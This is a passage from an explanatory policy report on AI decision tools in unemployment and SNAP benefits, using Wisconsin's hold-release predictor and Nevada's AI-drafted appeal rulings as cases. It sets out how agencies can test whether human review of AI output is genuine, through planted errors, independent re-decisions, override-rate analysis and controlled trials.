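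Google and a subcontractor, SpringML, built a predictive tool from nearly three million holds that staff had already resolved. For each open hold, the tool predicted whether the department could remove the hold and gave a confidence score between 0 and 1. The department considered only predictions that scored above a minimum of 0.7 or 0.8, depending on the type of prediction.

The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau (2021) reported that staff chose which holds to remove in batches, calculated a projected error rate for each batch and asked managers to approve it. Between December 2020 and June 2021, the department removed 169,257 holds this way, almost 6 percent of all the holds it removed that fiscal year. Holds that the tool didn't clear stayed in place for a person to review, and the department said it denied nobody based on a prediction.

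Civil servants approved every batch of releases, but a manager who approves tens of thousands at once has not considered any of the claims. The releases were therefore not recommendations that an official adopted case by case. The auditors thought the department might struggle to show that government staff had done the work federal rules reserve for them. The department replied that its own merit staff had made all the discretionary decisions. It asked the US Department of Labor for written assurance, but the federal department declined.

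The projected error rate ranged from 5.5 to 26.8 percent, depending on the week. Between 11 and 18 December 2020, the department removed 45,913 holds at projected rates of 22.7 to 23.7 percent, so it expected roughly 10,400 to 10,900 of those removals to be wrong.

That was less reckless than it sounds, because the other 35,000 or so holds were on claims that had been stuck for no good reason. The Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Processing Certain Unemployment Insurance Claims* (2020) found that initial claims from a sample of 250 people took 13 weeks on average to resolve, and that the department was responsible for 11 of those weeks. A wrongly released hold did not always lead to a payment. When it did, state law treated the overpayment as the department's error and did not let it collect the money. Automatic approval would be much less generous in a state that does reclaim such payments,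 because a family could spend money it was never entitled to and owe it back a year later.

The auditors' main objections were that the department had set no error rate above which managers would refuse a batch, and that it hadn't adequately monitored whether the tool stayed accurate. It relied instead on a comparison with staff decisions from November 2020.

The department disputed the criticism of its monitoring. It said it had accepted high error rates only while the backlog was exceptional, and that the rate had been between 2.2 and 4.1 percent since mid-September 2021. But these figures were still projections from the November 2020 test. They show that the department had become more selective about which holds to release, and they would have been the same if the tool had become less accurate.

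The department gave several reasons for not checking a sample of newer holds by hand. It said that no relevant law or policy had changed, so the accuracy of the holds should not have changed either. But the people claiming in spring 2021 may have differed from those who claimed in 2019, and only a check could have shown whether that mattered. The department also said that a small sample would be less informative than the original test, but 400 randomly chosen holds are enough to distinguish an error rate of 20 percent from one of 10 percent. Finally, it said that claimants would have to wait while staff worked the sample, but staff could have avoided this delay by checking the holds after releasing them, as the auditors had suggested.

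The department had a better argument against retraining the tool on recent data. That data would include holds the tool itself had cleared, so its past mistakes would count as correct answers. Holds that staff work through from scratch do not have this problem. The auditors pointed out that they had asked for monitoring, not retraining.

The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development had stopped using the tool by the end of June 2022, and the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau reported a year later that the department had addressed the finding. In testimony from November 2023, the department said the project had laid the groundwork for its later methods of protecting the programme, and that fraud overpayments made up only 0.4 percent of payments in 2022. That figure is of little use in judging the tool, because someone who is paid after a mistaken release has usually not committed fraud.

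This design also affects the people whose claims the tool does not release. Suppose 100 claims are on hold and staff would release 80 of them. The tool releases 60, 54 of them correctly. Staff should still release 26 of the remaining 40, or 65 percent. A caseworker who knows that the tool passed over these claims may start to doubt them all, even though most of the claimants are entitled to a release. An agency can reduce this risk by mixing these claims with new ones and not showing the caseworker which ones the tool has seen.

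### What the reviewer has to do

For every other output, an official has to weigh the case. The agency decides how officials do this, often without much thought, when it lays out the screen and sets the daily target.

A reviewer who records an outcome and the main reason for it before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare that answer with, rather than just checking it. The research reviewed in Green (2021, latest version 2022) gives some support to this order. However, the software's forecast still changed what the employment caseworkers in Fribourg did, even though they recorded their own guess before seeing it.

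Committing to an answer can also make a reviewer reluctant to change it, which would add to underreliance on the AI. The agency should treat a change of mind as normal and ask only what prompted it. A first view is useful only if the reviewer has read enough to form one, so the system has to show the case file before asking for an answer.

**Opening the right documents.** Reviewers naturally check the evidence a draft cites. Suppose a draft refuses benefits to a woman dismissed for absence, on the ground that she gave no medical reason. The draft quotes the employer's letter accurately and cites the correct rule, but the software failed to read an attachment containing her doctor's note. Checking every citation would not reveal the mistake.

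The screen should therefore list every document in the file and mark those the software did not use. If time is short, the reviewer should open the marked documents first. An agency can also require staff to open certain documents, such as the claimant's statement, before they approve a denial. Software can record that someone opened a document, but that doesn't show they read it.

Reviewers need enough time to read and weigh the evidence. An hour-long hearing produces a transcript of about 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. A reviewer who wasn't at the hearing can't read it in 20 minutes, let alone weigh it against the other evidence. An agency should set review times based on its own files, allowing more for long ones. An average review time hides rushed refusals of complicated claims because it combines them with quick approvals of simple ones.

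Green made the same complaint to the *Financial Times* about people who oversee algorithms in general. They have many cases to review and a tight schedule, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

The reviewer should be able to reject the AI's output without anyone's permission, and to put the case on hold while asking for more evidence. If the agency wants a supervisor to approve some decisions, it should choose them by what is at stake for the claimant. For example, every denial above a certain amount might need a second signature, whether or not the reviewer agreed with the software. If only disagreements need a supervisor's approval, agreeing becomes easier than disagreeing, which may be what happened with mistaken flags in Allegheny County.

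**Making disagreement as easy as agreement.** The most obvious obstacle to disagreeing is time. If a reviewer has a target of 20 cases a day and rejecting a draft means an hour of writing, each rejection puts several other cases behind schedule. The agency can exempt cases with rejected drafts from the target. It can also ask for a short written reason whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees.

Another solution is to reverse the order, so that the reviewer reads the file, chooses the outcome and notes the findings before the software writes the ruling. This keeps most of the time saved on typing and makes a refusal no easier to produce than an approval. However, the reviewer loses a second opinion, and the software can write plausible reasons for a bad decision. No published trial seems to have compared the two orders in a benefits office, so an agency would have to test this for itself.

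### Warnings, confidence scores and quoted rules

Vendors and agencies often prefer to add something to the screen because it is cheaper than giving staff more time. There is less evidence for these additions than their popularity suggests.

A warning about a specific problem, such as "Two of the seven attachments could not be read," is more useful than a general warning that the AI can make mistakes, because the reviewer knows where to look. A general warning applies to every case, so it doesn't help staff identify the wrong suggestions. If it has any effect, it makes them more doubtful about good and bad suggestions alike. Training has a similar weakness, and the studies in Green's review give little reason to expect it to fix automation bias.

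Confidence scores could do the same if they were well calibrated, meaning that about 77 of every 100 answers with a score of 0.77 are right. Agencies can easily assume that a fairly high score is safe. Wisconsin set its minimum score at 0.7 or higher and still projected that over a fifth of its releases in one December week would be wrong.

Scores can also direct attention away from errors. Suppose 800 of 1,000 suggestions have a score of 0.95 and the other 200 have a score of 0.6. If the scores are accurate, 40 of the high-scoring suggestions and 80 of the low-scoring ones are wrong. Staff who concentrate on the low scores will find errors much faster, but if they approve the high-scoring suggestions unread, they will miss a third of the errors.

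Quoted rules give a caseworker something to check, but workers in the emissions experiment missed most rule-based errors even with the rules on their screens. An accurate quotation can also mislead by leaving out a condition. For example, a quoted passage may allow a deduction for medical travel when a sentence two paragraphs later limits it to older or disabled people. The quotation should link to its place in the manual, and the reviewer should have to match each condition to a fact in the file.

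Green's review includes evidence that explanations of how the AI reached its answer often fail to help people spot bad advice and can make them more trusting of it. An explanation is most useful when it refers to something outside the software, such as a pay stub or a regulation, that could prove it wrong.

### Nevada's appeals tool

Nevada has chosen to have AI draft rulings in unemployment appeals, where claimants go to get an earlier mistake corrected. A state employee called an appeals referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from both sides and issues a written decision. In the new process, described in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), software transcribes the Zoom hearing. Google's AI compares the transcript with earlier cases and with state and federal law, and gives the referee a recommended decision. The referee then verifies the findings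 and the law. The AI can recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*.

In Nevada, the official description of who decides has changed more than the process has. The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* that the original plan was for the AI to issue a ruling and an employee to check that it was correct. A year later, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation entered the project for a technology award. In its entry, *Transforming Public Service*, the department called the tool an "assistant" and wrote that referees "retain complete decision-making authority". In both versions, the software proposes an outcome and a state employee checks it.

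The arrangement's one real strength is that the referee has held the hearing and seen the witnesses answer questions, and so can form a view before the draft arrives. Few reviewers of AI output know as much about the case. This advantage shrinks if the draft arrives days later, after a dozen other hearings, or if the referee gets used to waiting for the draft before thinking about the case.

#### Where the time goes

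The AI takes about five minutes to produce a ruling, and the referee's review adds 10 to 30 minutes. Without the tool, the same work takes between 10 minutes and several hours, so the state may save no time on simple appeals. The time figures come from The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, published in March 2026.

Suppose the state has 1,000 appeals. In this invented mix, half would take a referee 10 minutes without the tool and half would take three hours. Referees would need about 1,580 hours to write the rulings themselves, but about 330 hours if they spent 20 minutes reviewing each of the tool's drafts. The 10-minute appeals would take twice as long, so all of the saving would come from the three-hour ones.

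Those are presumably the appeals with the most documents or disagreement. If referees used to spend most of the three hours typing, little is lost. If they spent the time working out what had happened, the software now does that work and they have at most half an hour to check it. The state should time a few referees to find out which is true before it relies on the saving.

#### What 90 percent means

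The contract with Google requires a 90 percent success rate, meaning that state workers consider the tool's decision correct nine times out of ten. The state wants the true rate to be a bit higher. At exactly 90 percent, 100 of 1,000 drafts would be wrong. If referees caught half of them, 50 wrong rulings would go out with a referee's approval. If they caught only 18.5 percent, as the Los Angeles caseworkers did, more than 80 would go out.

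The errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. A tool that is right in 90 percent of 1,000 appeals could make 30 errors in 750 simple appeals and 70 in 250 complicated ones, where a half-hour review is least adequate. A ruling can also reach the right result but cite the wrong law, which the claimant may discover only in court. During testing, Nevada's tool sometimes cited the wrong state law and did not gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, has said that both problems are fixed.

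All of this assumes that the tool really is right 90 percent of the time. The contract counts what staff judge to be correct, so an error they miss counts as a success. If referees accept every correct draft, then

measured success rate = 1 − (share of drafts that are wrong) × (catch rate).

The measured rate is exactly 90 percent in every row of this table.

| Catch rate | Wrong drafts per 1,000 | Drafts referees correct | Wrong rulings issued |
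|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 18.5% | 541 | 100 | 441 |

A tool that was wrong more often than right could therefore meet the target if referees caught errors as rarely as the Los Angeles caseworkers did. A referee who never disagreed would give any tool a perfect score. The last row shows that meeting the contract figure doesn't establish that a tool is accurate. It isn't a forecast, because Nevada's referees know the law and the case far better than caseworkers answering from memory. The figure could also understate the tool's accuracy if referees reject correct drafts.

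The state's testing on old appeals was less circular, if staff compared the drafts with rulings that referees had written without AI. That would measure agreement with referees, who also make mistakes, but the drafts could not have influenced them. Live appeals have no independent ruling to compare with the draft. The department said in its award entry that it plans to use referees' decisions and feedback to refine the AI. If referees defer to the drafts, the department will be training the tool on the tool's own mistakes, which Wisconsin feared would happen if it retrained its tool.

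#### Since the rollout

In March 2026 the department expected to start using the tool within weeks. The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, a later opinion piece by the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, states that the tool has rolled out. The department does not appear to have published any results since then, so outsiders can't tell how many drafts referees change or how their rulings fare on further appeal. The award entry lists a cut of up to 75 percent in decision time and better consistency between cases. But the department submitted the entry in 2025, before live use, so it can't describe how the tool performs in practice.

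Driscoll expects referees to defer to the AI because they have 10 to 30 minutes to second-guess a $2.6 million system that their director has championed, and anyone who keeps rejecting its drafts becomes a bottleneck. He offers no evidence from referees. Still, the department could change the incentives he describes, for instance by telling referees that it will not count rejected drafts against them. The department says two state workers take part in each case. The second worker provides some protection if they reach a view without knowing the first worker's, since otherwise they could defer to that colleague as well as to the AI.

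### Ben Green's case against relying on human review

Sewell answered worries about the tool by saying that "we have to have human review with everything that we do". Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks assurances like this can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws.

Policies that require human review of AI outputs have two flaws. The first is that people generally can't do the job that the policies give them. The second follows from the first, and it is that a requirement meant to restrain a faulty tool ends up legitimising it. If everyone believes that a human will catch the errors, an agency can adopt the tool without having to fix it or defend it. When critics point out that the tool cites the wrong law, for example, the agency can answer that a referee checks every ruling.

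Human oversight also shifts blame onto the reviewer, which Green argues lets vendors and agencies avoid answering for harm. Suppose a referee approves a draft that overlooks a doctor's note, and the claimant loses her home before a court reverses the ruling. The referee's name is on the ruling, and the referee did fail to open the attachment. But Google built the software, the department bought it, and managers decided how long the review should take.

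He would replace it with what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision at all, and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the tool without approval. The AI's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the tool can be trusted. By that standard, a reliable tool could do much of the work of adding up wages under a fixed rule, but it should do much less to settle whether a worker quit or was dismissed.

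Nevada went some way towards this. State officials approved the contract in August 2024, and the department then delayed the rollout because it wanted the tool to be more accurate. But the department was testing only the software, and Green's standard also calls for evidence about referees using it, which the contract measure can't supply. The department also doesn't need claimants' consent to use the AI in their appeals, which is one of state lawmakers' complaints.

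Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms is probably too broad, because child protection staff in Colorado and Allegheny County seem to have used other evidence to make up for gaps and errors in the algorithms' scores. But the results depend heavily on the details of each arrangement, which supports his demand for evidence about each one.

A more practical objection is that offices without AI are also slow and often wrong, and claimants already suffer for it. In May 2021, Wisconsin's unemployment agency resolved only 17.5 percent of appeals within 45 days, against a required 80 percent, according to WisPolitics' *DWD officials working to modernize systems following latest LAB report* (2021). In 2019, before the pandemic and the predictive tool, judges reversed the agency's determination in 4,693 of 13,466 claimants' appeals, or 35 percent. If an agency must prove that its AI and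 its reviewers work well together before it can start using the AI, claimants will keep waiting in the meantime for decisions that may be wrong.

The delays were serious, but the 35 percent figure covers only determinations that claimants appealed, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Some may also have brought new evidence. The error rate for all determinations was probably much lower, so comparing the 35 percent with the tool's projected error rates doesn't show that the staff made more errors than the tool would.

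The objection is a good reason not to require that AI be close to perfect before an agency uses it. The tool should be compared with the same office working without it, including what happens to people while they wait. But Green asks for evidence, and gathering it need not take long. Before launch, Wisconsin compared its tool's predictions with how staff handled 27,600 holds that they resolved within two weeks. Nevada spent well over a year testing its software, and could have used a few weeks of that time to see how referees handled drafts containing known mistakes.

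The case for moving quickly also depends on what the AI is allowed to do. In Wisconsin, people entitled to benefits were stuck in a queue, and a tool that could only release their claims addressed that problem. The same emergency would be a much weaker reason to let an AI draft denials, because a hurried reviewer who signs one in error also shortens the queue, but the claimant then has to start again with an appeal.

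## Testing whether the review is real

An agency can gather the evidence Green asks for, but it needs more than the share of recommendations that officials accept, which is the easiest figure to collect. Suppose two offices both report 99 percent agreement. In the first, the tool is right 99 percent of the time and officials correct every mistake. In the second, the tool is right only 80 percent of the time and officials catch one error in 20. Out of 10,000 recommendations, the first office lets no errors through, while the second lets through 1,900.

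### What an override rate can prove

The override rate is 100 percent minus the agreement rate, so it has the same weakness. It becomes useful once the agency also knows how often the tool is wrong. If 10 percent of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers override 3 percent of the total, they change 300 outcomes. Even if every change corrects an error, they miss 700 of the 1,000 errors.

If *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the share of right recommendations that reviewers reject, then

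override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Because *f* can't be negative, the override rate divided by the error rate gives the highest possible catch rate, which is 30 percent here. The actual catch rate will be lower if reviewers also reject some good recommendations. Every row of this table fits an override rate of 3 percent.

| Right recommendations rejected | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
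|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 700 |
| 90 | 210 | 790 |
| 270 | 30 | 970 |

In the last row, reviewers reject 3 percent of both the right and the wrong recommendations, which is no better than rejecting 3 percent at random.

A low override rate can therefore prove that errors are getting through, but reviewers may still be missing errors when the rate is high. The calculation also requires the tool's error rate. If only 3 percent of the recommendations were wrong, the same 300 overrides could have caught every error. Nevada's 90 percent target doesn't provide that rate, because it counts only the errors that referees notice.

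### Deciding a sample of claims again

To find the tool's error rate, an agency can have other officials decide a random sample of claims again. They need the whole file but must not see the AI's output or the original decision, since either could sway them. Wisconsin never ran such a check on the holds its tool released.

The sample has to include claims where the official agreed with the tool, because any tool errors the official missed will be among them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing cases of agreement to find rubber-stamping.

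Benefits agencies already employ people who do similar work. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes how state auditors draw a random sample of SNAP households every month, re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new information. In unemployment insurance, quality assurance teams review a random sample of determinations each quarter. An agency could use the same staff, as long as it hid the AI's output from them.

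The new interview matters because some errors can't be detected from the file. If an applicant never mentioned a second job, neither the tool nor the official could have found it by reading the file. The agency should count such errors when it reports how accurate its payments are, but leave them out when it judges the reviewers.

A random sample of claims measures the tool's error rate more precisely than it measures how often officials catch those errors. Suppose officials decide 400 claims again and find that the tool was wrong on 40. The tool's error rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) of 7 to 13. If the original officials had corrected 12 of the 40, their catch rate would be 30 percent, but the interval would run from 18 to 45. To find 100 wrong recommendations this way, officials would have to decide about 1,000 claims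 again.

### Planting errors

An agency can test its reviewers by deliberately giving them recommendations it knows are wrong, mixed with others it knows are right, and counting how many of each they reject. The correct recommendations are needed because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that laboratories in the United States must test samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples, or face sanctions. It proposes a similar test for people who oversee AI at the companies that develop it. In Britain, the ICO's *Human review* guidance lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for checking that reviewers' input is meaningful.

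**Choosing the errors.** The planted errors should resemble the ones the tool makes, including those that are hard to catch. Experts are not very good at guessing which ones will be hard. Gosciak and colleagues sorted their SNAP questions by difficulty with help from quality control auditors, then sorted them again by how well caseworkers had answered them. Only 61 percent of the "easy" questions and 52 percent of the "hard" ones kept their label. Some of this mismatch is chance, since few caseworkers answered each question, but an agency would still be wise to try its planted errors on a few staff first.

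The simplest way to test reviewers without putting claimants at risk is to use copies of closed cases with the names and dates changed. Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably take more care than usual, so the agency should mix the copies into the ordinary queue if it can.

Planting errors in live claims is more realistic than planting them in copies, but also more dangerous. An official outside the test should properly decide each claim before the reviewer sees it. The system must then hold the reviewer's decision and send out only the official's, on time. An agency that can't guarantee this should use copies, because a live test could wrongly deny someone benefits.

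**Spacing out planted errors.** In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants oversaw work by AI agents (software that carries out tasks on its own), and some of that work had defects with no visible sign. Participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects that came right after a failure they could see, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an agency that plants several errors in a row, or reports each miss immediately, may measure only a short burst of alertness. Participants were also often highly confident after missing a defect, so asking reviewers how sure they were can't replace a test.

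Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors. The 95 percent confidence interval for their catch rate is roughly 22 to 40 percent. If the tool then makes 1,000 real errors that are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, roughly 600 to 780 will get through. The interval should be wider if only a handful of reviewers took the test, because one careless person could account for many of the misses.

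Agencies can use the override rate to check the test itself. If reviewers catch 60 percent of planted errors, but their override rate on live cases shows they catch at most 30 percent of real errors, then the planted errors were too easy or the reviewers knew which cases were tests.

A catch rate of 30 percent can also hide a large difference between types of error. Suppose 50 of the planted errors would have wrongly denied a claim and 50 would have wrongly approved one. Reviewers catch 25 of the wrongful approvals (50 percent, with an interval of 37 to 63) but only 5 of the wrongful denials (10 percent, with an interval of 4 to 21). The intervals are far apart, so these reviewers are protecting the budget much better than they protect claimants.

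American agencies have a particular reason to keep the two counts separate, because the payment error rate that determines what a state owes excludes wrongful denials. Such denials seem to be common even without AI. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 agencies handled nearly half of SNAP denials improperly or without adequate notice. Since that figure includes faulty notices, the share of denied households that should have received benefits is probably lower.

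The catch rate also matters for planning. Chohlas-Wood simulated a system in which AI flags possible errors in SNAP cases and experienced staff check them before payment. Under the main assumptions, choosing cases by risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining scores with AI flags. One assumption was that staff would correct 80 percent of the real errors they were shown. The advantage held across a wide range of other values, but a state would need to measure its own staff's catch rate to know what it is.

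### Time per case and results for each reviewer

Timing can show that a review didn't happen, but not that one did. Chohlas-Wood cites a case study in which experienced caseworkers needed just under five minutes to check a household's income alone, and about seven and a half for a broader check. If officials approve denials in two minutes, including the time to open the file, they are checking very little. A 20-minute review is harder to interpret, because the official may have spent 15 of those minutes on the phone about another case. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who caught defects tended to take longer, but that pattern across people doesn't help in judging a single case.

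The agency should look at the shortest reviews and the longest files rather than at the average. It should also compare reviewers. If the system assigns claims at random, each reviewer should get about the same share of bad recommendations, so a reviewer who overrides 2 in 1,000 while colleagues override about 30 is almost certainly working differently. Someone then has to look at the cases to find out who is right.

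Overrides need checking too. The ICO's guidance expects organisations to log each override and the reason for it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests judging whether oversight is substantive by the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, and whether they were able to change outcomes. A respectable override rate is very weak evidence of real review if supervisors reverse most of the overrides.

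### Caseworkers alone, the tool alone and both together

An agency hopes that a reviewer with an AI tool will catch errors and make better decisions than the agency made before. To find out whether decisions have improved, it needs to compare those made by caseworkers alone, by the tool alone, and by caseworkers who see the tool's output.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how to compare officials with the tool, officials without it, and the tool alone, while never letting the tool decide a case. The tool produces a recommendation in every case, but the official sees it only in a random half. The tool-alone results come from its recorded recommendations.

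They applied the method to bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature or demands cash. In half the cases, the judge could see the recommendation of the PSA, the risk tool used there, and the decision matched it about 75 percent of the time. In the other half, the recommendation was hidden, and the decision still matched it 70 percent of the time. Seeing the recommendation changed agreement by less than six percentage points, so most of the agreement was not deference to the tool. Seeing it also didn't make the decisions significantly more accurate. The tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for people who would not have caused trouble.

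Such a study is harder to do for bail than for benefits. When a judge doesn't release someone on a signature, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released that way, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could often give only a range for how the tool would have performed alone. A benefits agency can usually go back and find out whether a household qualified.

Here is how the results might look in a benefits office, with invented figures for 1,000 claims in each arrangement.

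| | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Tool alone | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Both together | 84 | 28 | 112 |

The agency could truthfully announce that AI with human review had cut errors by 20 percent, even though wrongful denials have gone up by 40 percent. The reviewers have removed a net total of only 8 of the tool's 120 errors. The tool accounts for most of the drop in errors and all of the rise in wrongful denials.

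Comparing the new system with last year's results is easier than running a trial, but it can be misleading. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a tool for unemployment claims in Colorado. It suggested follow-up topics and drafted questions for the claimant and the employer, and adjudicators could edit the drafts. The state's quality assurance staff judged questions written by the tool alone, by adjudicators alone and by adjudicators using the tool.

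Adjudicators who used the tool did no better and worked no faster than those in the same trial who didn't, although the tool may have made their work more consistent. Most agencies would have bought it anyway, because adjudicators liked it and it did substantially better than the historical record. That improvement may be because people write better questions in a trial than when they have a queue, with or without AI. If so, the trial may also understate how much the tool would help a tired adjudicator on a busy day, which is a reason to test it again once it is in use.

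### Evaluation as part of due process

Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies have a constitutional reason to run tests like these. The government must follow fair procedures, known as due process, before it takes away someone's benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court said that deciding which procedures are enough requires weighing the person's interest, the government's interest (including cost), and the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of benefits, along with how much an extra safeguard would reduce that risk.

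An agency that has never measured its error rate doesn't know how likely its decisions are to be wrong or how many errors its reviewers catch, so it can't say what human review adds. Ho and colleagues conclude that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process.

They also doubt that individual lawsuits can test whether the review is real. After Michigan's MiDAS system wrongly accused people of fraud, a federal case shrank to four plaintiffs and focused largely on the wording of notices, with little attention to the system's design. The court gave the officials immunity. A state court did find that using untested automated decisions violated Michigan's constitution.

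It is uncertain whether courts will accept the argument. Judges are reluctant to order agencies to run studies, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, and *Mathews* has not so far produced a general duty to measure errors. The argument is stronger as a challenge to what agencies claim, because an agency that defends its tool by pointing to human review is making a claim about the risk of error and ought to have some evidence for it.

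Ho and colleagues' main example of a government body that did gather such evidence is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which has answered taxpayers' questions by phone since the 1970s. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, checked the answers by calling with test questions. The IRS objected to GAO's methods and began its own test calls in 1988. GAO's *IRS' Test Call Survey* reports that GAO found 64 percent of answers correct that year, while the IRS found over 70 percent.

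The IRS then tried to improve the answers with software. A system in Boston led employees through a series of questions to ask callers. Accuracy there rose by 21 percentage points between 1989 and 1990, and IRS officials wanted to install the system more widely.

GAO's *TSIS Needs Further Testing* (1991) explains why the gain was such weak evidence. The test calls measured whether the caller got the right answer, but not whether the employee had used the system properly, or at all. Employees were right every time when the system covered the question and they used it correctly, but 43 percent of the time when they misused it or didn't use it when it could have helped. This comparison isn't conclusive either, because the employees who used the system correctly may have been better at the job or had easier questions.

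Three other sites had gains about as large without the system. Officials there credited more attention from managers, a steadier workforce and guides that helped staff get all the facts from a caller. In Philadelphia, the IRS introduced the software and reorganised the work at the same time, so it was impossible to tell which change had made the difference.

A second system, in Dallas, let employees search tax publications by computer. On a measure the IRS designed for the trial, employees with the system answered correctly 94 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for those without it. On the test calls, employees with the system were right 76 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for those without it. GAO trusted the test calls more because experts had checked the answers carefully.

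In December 1990 the White House budget office refused the $41 million the IRS had asked for. Ho and colleagues present this as a result of GAO's criticism, but GAO's report came out six months later and attributes the refusal to the system's cost and the failure to show that it was worth it.

A benefits agency would repeat the Boston mistake if it gave a tool to half its caseworkers and compared only the two groups' decisions. If the decisions made with the tool were no better, the agency wouldn't know whether the tool gave bad advice or nobody had opened it. It should log when each caseworker saw the output, whether they had already chosen an outcome, and what they changed.

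### Cost, surveillance and disputed answers

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) explains that testing people requires staff with research skills, may need repeating whenever the software or the workforce changes, and may produce results that don't apply in other settings. A checklist is much cheaper, but an agency can pass it without catching a single error. According to Ho and colleagues, California's form for evaluating large technology contracts after the work is done has yes-or-no boxes for whether the work was on time, within budget and up to the contract's other requirements.

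The tests would add little to a large agency's workload. If reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of 200 test cases and other officials spend an hour on each of 400 claims they decide again, the tests take about 470 hours, plus the time to prepare the cases. Ordinary review of 100,000 claims at 20 minutes each takes over 33,000 hours, so those hours would add about 1.4 percent. The increase would be proportionally larger for a small agency because it needs nearly as large a sample, but it could share test cases with other agencies that run the same programme.

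Agencies can't substitute someone else's results for their own testing. In *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a report on oversight of AI in public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban note that research doesn't yet show which forms of oversight work in this setting, and conclude that agencies have to monitor their own. Ho and colleagues would match the amount of testing to the stakes. Software that digitises documents might need only spot checks, while a system that decides claims would need trials and continuing audits.

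They also consider the complaint that it is unfair to agencies to require an AI tool to pass tests that nobody set for the staff it assists. A strict requirement could leave a bad manual system in place because no one has measured how bad it is. They propose allowing small pilots with safeguards and letting agencies measure their staff and the tool at the same time. That seems right, and the three-way comparison measures both.

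Planted errors and timed reviews can feel like a trap to staff, and people who fear the results will protect themselves, perhaps by leaving files open to look thorough or by overriding a few good recommendations a week. The agency should tell staff that test cases exist and what it will do with the results, and should not set an override target. It should also be slow to judge individuals on a few test cases, because a reviewer who catches 3 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate from 11 to 60 percent.

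Individual results are still useful. Officials at the three tax helpline sites that improved without software said they had rewarded accurate employees and become better at spotting who needed training. But if most people in an office miss the same error, the cause is probably the screen, the workload or the tool.

The hardest objection is that some claims have no agreed right answer. Two careful officials can read the same statements and disagree about whether a man quit or was dismissed. The agency can limit planted errors to mistakes that nobody would defend, such as a missed doctor's note or the wrong year's wages, but this leaves the judgement calls untested.

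When the right outcome is disputed, an agency can still measure how often its officials agree with the tool. Suppose officials who can't see the tool's output reach the same outcome as the tool in 80 percent of disputed dismissals, and officials who can see it do so in 98 percent. Seeing the output changes about 18 outcomes in every 100. Some of those changes may be improvements, but the agency can no longer say that its officials would have reached the same view on their own.

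Experience with the IRS tax helpline suggests that imperfect tests are still worth having. GAO doubted that anyone could write a fully representative set of questions, but it and the IRS kept testing. GAO later reported that accuracy on the test questions rose from 63 percent in 1989 to 88 percent in 1992.

### Results that should end the use of the word

The agency should decide before it runs the tests which results would count as failure, because afterwards almost any figure can be explained away. The ICO expects organisations to document target accuracy rates and acceptable error in advance, but it sets no minimum catch rate. A reasonable starting point is that an output is a recommendation only if officials usually stop it when it is wrong. By that standard, an agency should drop the word if the tests show any of the following:

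- Reviewers miss most planted errors that would deny, cut or end a benefit, and even the top of the interval is below 50 percent. A catch rate of 30 in 100, with an interval of 22 to 40, fails.
- The tool makes a substantial number of errors, and officials who use it make about as many as the tool would alone. The trial has to be large enough to have shown a difference.
- Seeing the output makes officials accept wrong recommendations about as readily as right ones.
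- Most denials take less time than it would take to read the file, or supervisors routinely reverse overrides.

If independent officials find that the tool is wrong in one of every 200 claims, reviewers should agree with it nearly all the time, so a low override rate doesn't by itself show that the review is a formality. Planting errors in the tool's recommendations can show whether reviewers are still paying attention.

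A British agency that fails such a test may also have a legal problem. In a 2019 blog post, summarised by Data Protection Report, the ICO warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. An agency can end up making solely automated decisions without meaning to, as several employers in the ICO's recruitment research apparently did.

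An agency doesn't fix the review by no longer calling the tool's output a recommendation. Until a new test gives a better result, it should either stop using the output in denials or, where the law allows automated decisions, follow the rules for them. A US state has less choice with SNAP or unemployment claims, because civil servants have to make the determinations. It would have to take the tool out of those cases, or give its officials the time and information to disagree with the tool and then test the officials again.

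## Writing denial reasons that a claimant can check

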